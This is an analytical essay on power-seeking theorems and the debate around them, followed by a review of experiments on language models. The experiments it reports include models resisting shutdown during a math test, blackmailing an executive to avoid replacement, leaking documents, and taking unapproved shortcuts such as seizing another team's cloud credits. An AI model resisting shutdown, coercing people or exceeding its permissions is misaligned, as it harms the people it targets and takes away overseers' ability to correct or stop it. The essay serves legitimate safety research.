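Turner, the theorems' lead author, had been moving away from the older picture for some time. On AXRP in 2021, he said that maximizing an objective seemed an "unnatural or improper frame" for getting the properties we want from a transformative AI system. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he wrote that there was no good evidence or argument that future language models would pose an existential risk without anyone prompting them toward a large-scale task. He still worried about people turning models into agents and giving them large projects, and about states misusing them. He therefore no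 longer uses the theorems to forecast what trained systems will do by default.

### The wise fool

Ngo thought an optimal policy was too capable to represent a real agent, whereas Thorstad (2024) objects that the models make agents too simple. He argues that the case for catastrophe needs agents wise enough to overpower humanity despite active resistance. But the models represent these agents with tools from simple reinforcement learning, which give them no way to consider the reasons against overpowering humanity. Thorstad calls this the wise fool problem and credits earlier critics with raising it.

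Thorstad supports the objection with comparative psychology. Researchers often use reinforcement learning to model how animals think, but since the decline of behaviorism they have generally held that human thought also involves complex representations, reasoning and planning. A machine that could outwit everyone would presumably need at least as rich a description. He doubts that results about rewards on states apply to an agent that can think in many ways about whether to shut down.

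A defender can reply that an MDP doesn't describe how an agent thinks. An agent that reads moral philosophy and one that looks up numbers in a table might rank the same outcomes in the same order, and the theorems would then apply equally to both. Thorstad himself notes that training on simple rewards can produce complex internal processes. To fall outside the theorems' scope, an agent has to value outcomes differently, which greater sophistication doesn't guarantee.

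The reply works for a single agent but makes the rearrangements harder to believe. Suppose a robot values being off because its operators have asked it to stop. If we swap the values it assigns to being off and being in the kitchen, it goes to the kitchen even though its operators have asked it to stop. The new values are as legitimate as the old ones, but the reason for the old values doesn't support the new ones. This adds to Thorstad's doubt that an agent could easily have had rearranged values.

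Thorstad drops the wise-fool label in his 2026 paper but keeps part of the argument. He told GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving every living human tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. A chat reply is weak evidence of what a system would do with real power, but it shows that a system's response can depend on more than the literal goal in its instructions.

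### Redirecting a decision instead of optimizing it

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli argue that the earlier proofs relied on the fact that changing an optimal agent's goal redirects its choices, and that many agents that are far from optimal share this property.

Let p(X | θ) be the probability that a decision-maker brings about an outcome in the set X when its parameter is θ. The parameter may be a list of utilities, one for each outcome, but it can be anything that affects the decision. We compare a smaller set A with a larger set B. In the waiting game, A contains candy, and B contains chocolate and the hug. The decision-maker is retargetable from A to B if there is a single rearrangement φ such that:

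whenever p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), we have p(B | φθ) > p(A | φθ).

Applying φ to any setting that favors A gives one that favors B, so in every orbit at least as many settings favor B as favor A. The proof uses the same pairing argument as in 2021.

The main theorem covers cases with several such rearrangements. Suppose that for each orbit there are n rearrangements that each turn every setting favoring A into a permissible setting favoring B, and that no two of the resulting settings are the same. Then at least n times as many settings in the orbit favor B as favor A. In the waiting game, n is 2 for a maximizer, which gives the 2/3 bound mentioned earlier.

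To see how little this has to do with optimality, suppose that the utilities 10, 5 and 0 belong to the three end states in some order. Each of five decision-makers picks an end state and goes there:

- The maximizer picks the highest utility.
- The minimizer picks the lowest.
- The satisficer picks at random among the end states with a utility of at least 3.
- The Boltzmann agent picks each end state with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its utility.
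- The sampler draws an end state at random twice and keeps the better draw.

The table gives the probability that each of them waits. There are six orders, two for each row.

| Utility of candy | Maximizer | Minimizer | Satisficer | Boltzmann agent | Sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0.7% | 44% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 99.3% | 67% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% | over 99.9% | 89% |

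Every decision-maker except the satisficer is more likely to wait than to take the candy in four of the six orders. The satisficer is more likely to wait in two orders and equally likely to do either in the other four. The minimizer matters most for the charge of anthropomorphism because it has the same tendency as the maximizer, even though it seeks whatever it values least and so is nothing like a clever person who is good at getting what they want.

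All five rules depend only on the outcomes' utilities, not their names. Swapping the utilities of candy and chocolate therefore swaps the chances of picking them. Turner and Tadepalli prove that any rule based only on the options' expected utilities behaves this way, if the larger set contains copies of the smaller one and the swaps don't change the full set of options.

This counts against the idea that an agent would be safe if it settled for "good enough". Suppose a satisficing robot has 100 possible outcomes and ten of them, including shutdown, pass its threshold. Even if shutdown has the highest utility, the robot shuts down only 10% of the time, whereas a maximizer would always shut down. Turner came to think that decisions based on expected utility are hard to make safe because they are easy to redirect, not because agents maximize too hard.

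Some optimality remains, because each decision-maker in the table goes straight to the outcome it picked and so must be competent at getting there. Turner and Tadepalli distinguish turning a steering wheel at random from driving to a random destination. In the waiting game, an agent that picks a random end state waits with probability 2/3, but one that picks a random first action waits with probability 1/2. An agent that pressed random buttons in Pac-Man would probably die early.

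### Always taking the candy

If a decision-maker takes the candy whatever its parameter is, it can't be retargeted, because rearranging the parameter never changes its choice. Turner and Tadepalli call such a rule stubborn. Similarly, changing a utility function won't redirect an agent that ignores it and copies what people did in its training examples.

A partial bias is enough to break the guarantee. Suppose a maximizer adds a bonus of 3 to the utility of candy, perhaps because it encountered candy early in training. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, it still waits in four of the six orders. With utilities of 10, 9 and 0, it takes the candy in four of the six, because 9 plus the bonus is more than 10. Any bonus, however small, reverses the count if it exceeds the gap between the two highest utilities, but the tendency to wait remains if the gap is larger.

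A learner can also fail to be retargetable because it explores badly. If the sampler could never find the chocolate or the hug, it would always take the candy, and changing the utilities of the other two would not change its choice.

### Leaving the first room

Turner and Tadepalli apply their theory to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects treasure. The game is notoriously hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare. Turner and Tadepalli ask whether an agent will have left the first room by step 1,000.

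They first consider an agent that can reach any possible screen and chooses which one to see at step 1,000. Leaving makes far more screens possible, since there are more rooms, more scores and more combinations of items. If 5,000 final screens required leaving and 50 required staying, at least 100 times as many reward settings would favor leaving as staying.

Real learning algorithms can't search through every possible game. The paper therefore considers rewards that depend only on which items the player holds at the end, with one weight each for keys, swords, torches and amulets. DQN, a well-known algorithm from 2015, doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room under any weights, just as our earlier rule's choice about the candy was fixed.

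A better learner might explore three more rooms, so that it could finish with a key from the first room, a sword from elsewhere, or both. Suppose all the weights are positive and different. If the learner stays in the first room, the key must have a higher weight than the sword, or the learner would have gone to get the sword. Swapping those two weights makes it leave, so the learner is retargetable. But a learner that had discovered it could finish with both items would leave under any positive weights, so the swap matters only if the learner sometimes takes only the key. The argument excludes weights that are all negative, which would make it best to finish with nothing.

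Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a much better explorer, to be more retargetable still. This part of their argument is semi-formal and relies on existing knowledge of these algorithms. It suggests that more competent algorithms have a stronger tendency to leave the room. In 2022, they thought it was not yet dangerous to train an agent for a task, because agents couldn't learn action sequences complex enough to keep themselves running against their designers' wishes, but this reason becomes weaker as agents improve.

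### What takes the place of optimality

Anyone who uses the new theorem must choose which parameters can vary, and that choice can reverse the prediction. In Montezuma's Revenge, the first move can be up, down, left, right or jump. Suppose every move except down is fatal. If the parameters are rewards for the first move, at least four times as many settings favor one of the four fatal moves as favor down, so the agent tends to die. If the parameters are rewards for the final screen, most settings favor down, because surviving lets the agent reach more screens. Turner and Tadepalli consider an agent less concerning, but also less useful, if it can be retargeted only over its actions.

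"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" argues that useful algorithms will tend to be retargetable over outcomes, since people want to train agents for many different tasks. This is an engineering reason and doesn't depend on an analogy between agents and people. But the flexibility to do many tasks may not be the kind that the theorem needs. A company could build a robot that cleans whichever room its owner selects and always switches itself off at six o'clock. The owner can redirect it from the kitchen to the study, but no setting of the room selector keeps it on overnight.

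The settings in an orbit also still count equally, so the earlier doubts about turning a count into a forecast remain. In one of the paper's examples, the decision-maker's parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6. It chooses death if the number is 1 and survival otherwise, so five of the six settings lead to survival. But if an engineer always sets the number to 1, the decision-maker always chooses death.

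Finally, training has to respond to the parameter in the required way. For a maximizer this follows from the definition, but for a neural network we would have to show that swapping two rewards swaps the outcomes the trained agent brings about. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that very capable agents may pursue internal goals and that different reward settings would produce different goals. They support this by comparing agents to humans, writing that changing a person's reward circuitry "would presumably" change that person's priorities.

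This is the clearest case so far of an analogy replacing an assumption that the mathematics removed. The paper openly labels the passage as speculation and the comparison as an analogy, and experiments could show it to be wrong. Thorstad is right that the conjecture goes well beyond the formal results and needs its own argument. The usefulness of flexible training gives the conjecture some support, because engineers do change rewards to change behavior. But to apply the theorem to internal goals, we would also need to know that rearranging the rewards rearranges those goals in a matching way.

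### A family of agents and a single agent

Turner and Tadepalli describe retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the trained policy. Training with a different reward setting produces a different agent, so a claim about most settings is a claim about the range of agents a developer could have trained. Most of those agents may seek power even if the one the developer actually trained does not.

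The gap is very large in an example from an online discussion of the theorems. A robot can quit at any one of a million steps, and its reward function rewards quitting at only one of them. When the robot reaches step 436, carrying on is better under 999,564 of the million possible reward functions, and quitting is better under only one. But if engineers want the robot to quit at step 436, they can choose that one reward function, and a well-trained robot will quit.

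The family is more informative when nobody knows which setting produced the agent, or when people chose a setting without understanding its effects. Even then, we would need to know what each member would use power for. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a map-making robot that we would want to protect itself from deactivation so that it could finish the job.

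## Whether the theorems predict trained policies

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem describes a family of agents that a developer could have trained. To predict what one trained system will do, we also need four premises about that system:

- It has goals, and they stay fairly stable between training and use.
- We can write those goals as rewards on states.
- Training doesn't favor the exceptions, meaning the goals that make shutting down optimal.
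- The system can recognize the action that keeps its options open, and it can take that action.

Language models only partly meet the condition about goals. Tarsney pointed out in 2025 that they aren't particularly agentic on their own, but that developers turn them into agents by giving them an objective in words and letting them plan and act on it. An agent asked to correct a bill has a goal until the bill is correct. After that, it may have no preference about what happens, but the theorem about shutdown concerns where an agent ends up in the long run.

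Rewards defined on states poorly describe an agent whose preferences depend on what people ask of it. Thorstad (2026, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*) gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone but drops it on command. A reward function can describe this dog only if the states record whether anyone has given the command. An AI system might similarly prefer to keep working but prefer to stop once its operators ask. Even if the states record that request, the theorems give equal weight to goals that reverse this preference, although developers train systems to follow instructions.

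Developers can also train for the exceptions on purpose. Thorstad describes an experiment by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button made the game last longer. The reward encouraged agents to collect as many coins as they could in whatever time they had, and not to favor longer games over shorter ones. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly. Thorstad objects that such agents pass up the extra coins a longer game would bring. Still, the experiment shows that training can remove the preference for lasting longer, at least in a very simple world.

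More systems will be able to find and take option-preserving actions as AI improves. The premise about what training favors is harder to support, and a separate theorem addresses it.

### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that an agent learns some reward function under which its behavior in training was optimal, though not necessarily the one its trainers used. They call the set of all such functions the training-compatible goal set.

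Their example is CoinRun, a video game that rewards an agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behavior fit both a goal of reaching the coin and a goal of reaching the end. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

Krakovna and Kramar divide states into those the agent visited in training and those it didn't. They argue that rearranging the rewards on unvisited states still gives a goal that fits the training, because those rewards had no effect on what the agent earned in training. They then assume that training is equally likely to produce any of the goals that fit.

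In their shutdown setting, the agent arrives in a new state where one action leads to a terminal off state and the others lead elsewhere. It can't get back to any state it knows from training. Some of the states it can reach are recurrent, which means that some policy is certain to keep returning to them. The argument has three steps:

1. Take a goal that fits the training and makes shutting down optimal, and swap the reward for off with the reward for a recurrent state.
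2. The agent can now collect the larger reward repeatedly by staying on. If it cares enough about the future, shutting down is no longer optimal.
3. With n suitable recurrent states, there are n such swaps, and each produces a different goal that also fits the training. By Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set favor avoiding shutdown.

### A robot in a new building

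Suppose a company trains a cleaning robot in one house and then ships it to an office. From the lobby, the robot can switch itself off or enter one of three rooms and stay there. The rewards for off and the three rooms are 9, 4, 2 and 1 in some order, and the discount rate is 0.5. Krakovna and Kramar count the reward for off only once, but the robot collects a room's reward at every step it stays, so a room is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2 times its reward.

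If off has the 9, the best room is worth only 8, so the robot shuts down. If we swap the 9 with any room's reward, that room becomes worth 18 and the robot stays on. All these goals lead to the same behavior in the house, so we can't tell which one the robot has by watching it there. Off has the 9 in 6 of the 24 possible orders, so the robot avoids shutdown in the other 18, or 3/4 of them, which matches the formula for three rooms.

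A more patient robot never shuts down in this example. At a discount rate of 0.9, a room is worth ten times its reward, so the best room is worth at least 40. This is partly because the example was set up to count the reward for off only once. In the theorems of Turner and colleagues, the reward for a terminal state repeats forever, so the robot would shut down in 6 of the 24 orders no matter how patient it was.

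A room further away counts toward n only if the robot is patient enough. If the room is two steps away, staying there is worth more than one immediate visit only when the discount rate is above 0.5. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative, which rules out robots like the earlier one that shut down to escape a penalty for each time step.

The argument also requires that the robot couldn't reach the new rooms during training. If it could have walked from the house into one of them and never did, its behavior is evidence that it doesn't value that room very highly. Moving a large reward there could then produce a goal that doesn't fit its behavior in training.

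### Whether training draws goals at random

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that every fitting goal is equally likely. Thorstad objects to it much as he did in the old lady example, where listing more crimes made him no more likely to commit one. He adds that current AI systems learn general features of situations, so one that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it never encountered one in training.

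CoinRun supports this objection. If training had picked rewards for the new levels at random, the agent would have headed for some arbitrary place in each one. Instead, it consistently went to the end of the level, a simple goal closely related to the intended one. This is good evidence that several goals can fit the same training, but also evidence that they aren't equally likely.

The conclusion can still hold if training is somewhat biased toward shutdown. Suppose only one of the new states has a reward, and training makes that state ten times as likely to be off as to be any particular room. With n rooms, the robot avoids shutdown with probability n/(n + 10), which is 23% for three rooms and 91% for a hundred. A large number of options could outweigh a moderate bias, but only if the robot's goals distinguish between the hundred rooms.

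Training could also be biased the other way. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a capable system with misaligned goals would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalize bad behavior. It would then earn high rewards, so training would reinforce those goals. If so, treating all fitting goals alike could underestimate the danger.

Krakovna and Kramar present their assumptions as simplifications and ask others to investigate how likely those assumptions are to hold. We can't determine from the mathematics which way training is biased, so we have to look at what trained systems do.

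### A shutdown notice during a math test

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, asked thirteen leading language models to work through a list of math problems. Partway through, each model received a message that requesting the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

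Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. Instructing models to comply lowered resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when the prompt added that models should comply even if it interrupted their task, but fell to 2% when the prompt put shutdown above any other instruction.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, run 1,000 times for each set of instructions:

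| Instructions about shutdown | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| None in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the problems | 100% |

The 7% figure overstates the resistance, because the researchers counted anything but immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to hand in answers early. The instructions that gave shutdown priority also worked on o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. In runs where Gemini didn't comply, its written reasoning referred to finishing the task or saving its progress. The researchers concluded that conflicting instructions were a simpler explanation than a survival drive. They added that a mild preference for survival could still exist, and that Palisade's clarified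 prompts had worked less well than theirs.

A commenter replied that this was instrumental convergence. The model avoided being turned off because that would prevent it from finishing its task, and clear instructions might have outweighed that reasoning. In response, one of the researchers distinguished a narrow version, in which a model protects the task it has just received, from a general one, in which training has made it preserve itself whatever it is doing. He thought the narrow version was enough to explain the results. The commenter saw no real difference, because a model that applied the same reasoning to more tasks would arrive at the general version.

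In the last row of the table, the models had already handed in their answers, and all three complied with shutdown every time. A model that cares only about its assignment has no reason to resist at that point, but an agent with a randomly drawn reward function would usually still do better by staying on. The experiment therefore supports the simple reasoning in Omohundro's chess example but not the idea that training leaves a model with one of many arbitrary long-run goals.

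Training that rewards finished tasks may instead explain Grok 4's behavior. It could strengthen a tendency to work around interruptions, which might persist even when the model is told to stop. These figures don't show whether Grok 4 had that tendency or weighed its instructions differently.

### Blackmail and a successor with the same goals

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested sixteen models from several companies in a 2025 study called *Agentic Misalignment*. Each model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. In the main version, the model's instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests, and its successor would work against that goal. In another version, the model had no assigned goal, and the emails said its successor would have exactly the same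 priorities. The table shows how often some of the models tried blackmail in 100 runs:

| Model | Successor with opposing goals | Successor with the same goals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |

According to the instrumental argument, an agent loses little by letting a successor take over if the successor will pursue the same goals, as Bostrom noted about software that can copy itself. GPT-4.1 behaved as this argument predicts, but Claude Opus 4's behavior hardly depended on whether the successor shared its goals. In their written reasoning, models sometimes doubted that the successor really had the same priorities, and sometimes immediately stated that self-preservation is critical. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes.

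No model attempted blackmail when there was no threat and no conflict of goals. This shows that the threat and the conflict mattered, but removing them also removes most of the drama from the story. The blackmail rates provide little evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers had revised the scenario to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave and had closed off the honest alternatives. They also warned that the affair was mentioned so prominently that it may have seemed like a detail the model was supposed to use.

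In a separate experiment, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals, one at a time, and tested whether it would leak secret documents to a rival company that shared its goal. It did so in 84% of runs when its goal was individual autonomy but in only 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first. The rate was above half for three of the eight goals. This is the closest the study comes to counting goals, but nothing threatened the model, and the leak wouldn't have given it more influence at the company, so the experiment measures what the model would do for a goal rather than whether most goals lead it to keep its options open.

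### Behavior learned from stories

Language models learn from human writing before developers train them to be assistants. That writing includes accounts of people who fear death and stories about machines that refuse to be turned off. A model might resist shutdown because characters in its position usually do.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence for this explanation in *Teaching Claude Why*. They considered whether Anthropic's later training had accidentally encouraged the blackmail, directly or as a side effect, but concluded that the main cause was that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, which didn't prepare the model to act as an agent. They think the model treated the blackmail prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned from earlier text about how an AI would act.

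In one test scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI was not named Claude. The incentives were the same, so nothing in the instrumental argument explains the difference. It would make sense if safety training had shaped a character called Claude and the model was now playing someone else.

They also trained models on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, none of them about blackmail or the other test scenarios. The stories alone reduced misbehavior. A larger set, combined with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

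These experiments show that the text a model is given can change how it responds to the same threat. They don't prove that science fiction caused the original behavior, because the researchers added good stories without removing bad ones. The stories may also have changed the model's values, and an agent with better values would choose differently even if it reasoned purely from its goals.

An earlier Anthropic result counts against the simplest version of the imitation explanation, in which the model is only playing along with a story. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it attempted blackmail 55.1% of the time when it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of the time when it wrote that the situation was a test. What a model writes may not reflect how it reached its decision, but a model that was only playing along should have been at least as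 willing to attempt blackmail in a test.

Imitation could also explain behavior that the theorems don't obviously predict. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which AI models acted to preserve other models. Keeping another model running preserves a model's own options only if the other model is useful to it. The researchers suggested that the models might be generally averse to harming other agents. The article raised the possibility that the models learned this from human writing, in which people protect loved ones and even strangers.

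If imitation is the main cause, the likeness to humans is real, and that likeness, rather than the theorems, predicts the behavior. Zador and LeCun argued that machines lack a survival instinct because they didn't evolve, but a language model could acquire something similar by learning from people who did. The comparison with humans would then be a sound reason to expect resistance to shutdown, but only from machines trained on human writing. The theorems are supposed to apply to any agent with the right structure.

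### When a shortcut stops being useful

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) came closer to testing the mechanism because it varied whether a shortcut helped with the task. It gave ten models seven realistic office computing jobs, such as keeping a cloud service running when its budget was short. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team without approval. Some shortcuts involved gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, while others were just convenient.

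The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 for none. The researchers changed one condition at a time, with 210 runs for each version:

| Change | Shortcuts before | Shortcuts after |
|---|---|---|
| Block the official procedure | 4 | 37 |
| Permit the shortcut | 4 | 17 |
| Make a permitted shortcut useless | 17 | 1 |
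| Describe success as critical | 4 | 4 |

The models nearly stopped taking the shortcut when it no longer helped, which suggests they had been taking it because it was useful. Describing success as critical or adding language about existential stakes had no effect. If the models had been acting out a dramatic story, we might have expected more drama to produce more misbehavior. In 74 of the 83 cases the researchers judged clear, the model had tried the official procedure first.

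Usefulness still did not explain most of the behavior. With the official procedure blocked, an agent that cared only about finishing would have taken the shortcut every time it could, but the models took it in 37 of 210 runs. In one job that was short of credits, GLM-5.1 took another team's, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. In a smaller follow-up, reminding the two Gemini models of the policy reduced shortcuts from 13 of 18 runs to 4 of 18. Giving them an approved way to report the problem worked equally well.

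Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that an action's usefulness for one task doesn't establish that it is useful for many final goals. Their experiment supports one step in the argument for instrumental convergence, that an agent may break a rule because doing so serves its goal. It doesn't test how many goals such an action would serve, because the user's instructions supplied the goal each time.

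### Before and after reinforcement learning

If training a model to earn rewards makes it more goal-directed, we might expect more reinforcement learning to produce more instrumental behavior. In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues created InstrumentalEval to test whether models trained this way are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. It has 76 tasks in areas such as evading shutdown, making copies of oneself and pretending to be aligned. A second AI model judges whether each response shows the behavior.

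Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used these tasks to follow one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. Its developers first trained it on example answers, then on comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check. The share of responses showing instrumental behavior rose and then fell:

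| Stage of training | Instrumental responses |
|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% |
| After comparisons | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The figure for a larger model from the same family fell from 35.5% after training on example answers to 22.4% at the end of training. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct answers gives a model little direct incentive to gather resources or protect itself.

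The exact percentages aren't reliable. When a second judge scored the same responses, the two judges agreed on only 69% of them on average, and on 55% at the peak. Statistical tests support the drop from the first stage to the final model, although the paper's abstract and main text give different p-values for it. The evaluation also cut off responses after 1,024 tokens (word fragments), so if later training made the model reason at greater length, it may have reached a plan less often before the cutoff. The tasks measure what a model writes in reply to prompts that can be leading. In one, an AI is organizing a climate conference that skeptics plan to attend, and the prompt asks whether it would consider subtle ways of handling them.

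The study doesn't test the theorems directly, since the researchers didn't vary the reward or the number of options. But the results fit poorly with Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that training draws goals for unfamiliar situations at random. Under that assumption, rewarding correct answers to checkable problems should have had no consistent effect on how the model responded to the prospect of shutdown.

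### "Proven or measured"

Clark (2026) takes a stronger view of the evidence in *The Veto Variable*, writing that power-seeking is "proven or measured" wherever proof and measurement are currently possible, rather than a hypothesis about future superintelligences. Clark's examples are the theorems about optimal policies, Krakovna and Kramar's result about learned goals, and POWERplay, a software toolkit that measures incentives to seek power in small simulated worlds.

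"Proven" is accurate only if we state the assumptions. Krakovna and Kramar proved what follows if an agent learns a goal and training draws that goal at random. They didn't prove that training does this, and Clark acknowledges that their result is analytic rather than experimental. "Measured" is also easy to misread, because measuring how much an agent would gain from more options is different from observing a trained agent try to get them.

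Clark's more cautious remarks fit the evidence better. He grants that nobody knows whether the most advanced systems internally represent shutdown as a cost, and writes that knowing the direction of an effect without its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction". The experiments with language models show that some models resist shutdown or break rules under some conditions, but not that they do so because most goals favor such behavior.

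### An experiment that could separate the explanations

In most of these experiments, the wording and the incentives would lead to the same behavior. The event that would stop the model from working is also called a shutdown, and the instructions usually include an unfinished task. Researchers could separate the two influences by training many copies of a model to pursue different goals, instead of giving the goals in a prompt. They could then put each copy in an unfamiliar simulated workplace with two buttons and let it see what each button does.

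One button would permanently end the copy's work but have a dull label, such as "archive". The other would be labeled "shutdown" but only pause the copy for a second. In some runs, another copy would take over and finish the work. The explanations predict different behavior:

| Explanation | What the copy should avoid |
|---|---|
| It reasons from a goal it has learned | The archive button, unless another copy will finish the work |
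| It imitates human writing | The shutdown button |
| It follows instructions to finish a task | Neither button, if the prompt contains no task |
| It has a habit from training | Whichever button resembles the obstacles it learned to get around |

Avoiding the archive button would show that a copy reasons from its goal, but the theorems also predict what share of copies should avoid it. Researchers could test this prediction by changing how many lasting outcomes are available to a copy that stays on. If training draws goals the way Krakovna and Kramar assume, at least 50% of copies should avoid the button when there is one such outcome, at least 75% when there are three and at least 90% when there are nine. If only 40% avoided it with nine, the assumption about how goals are randomly drawn would be wrong for that kind of training, even if every copy reasoned perfectly from its goal.
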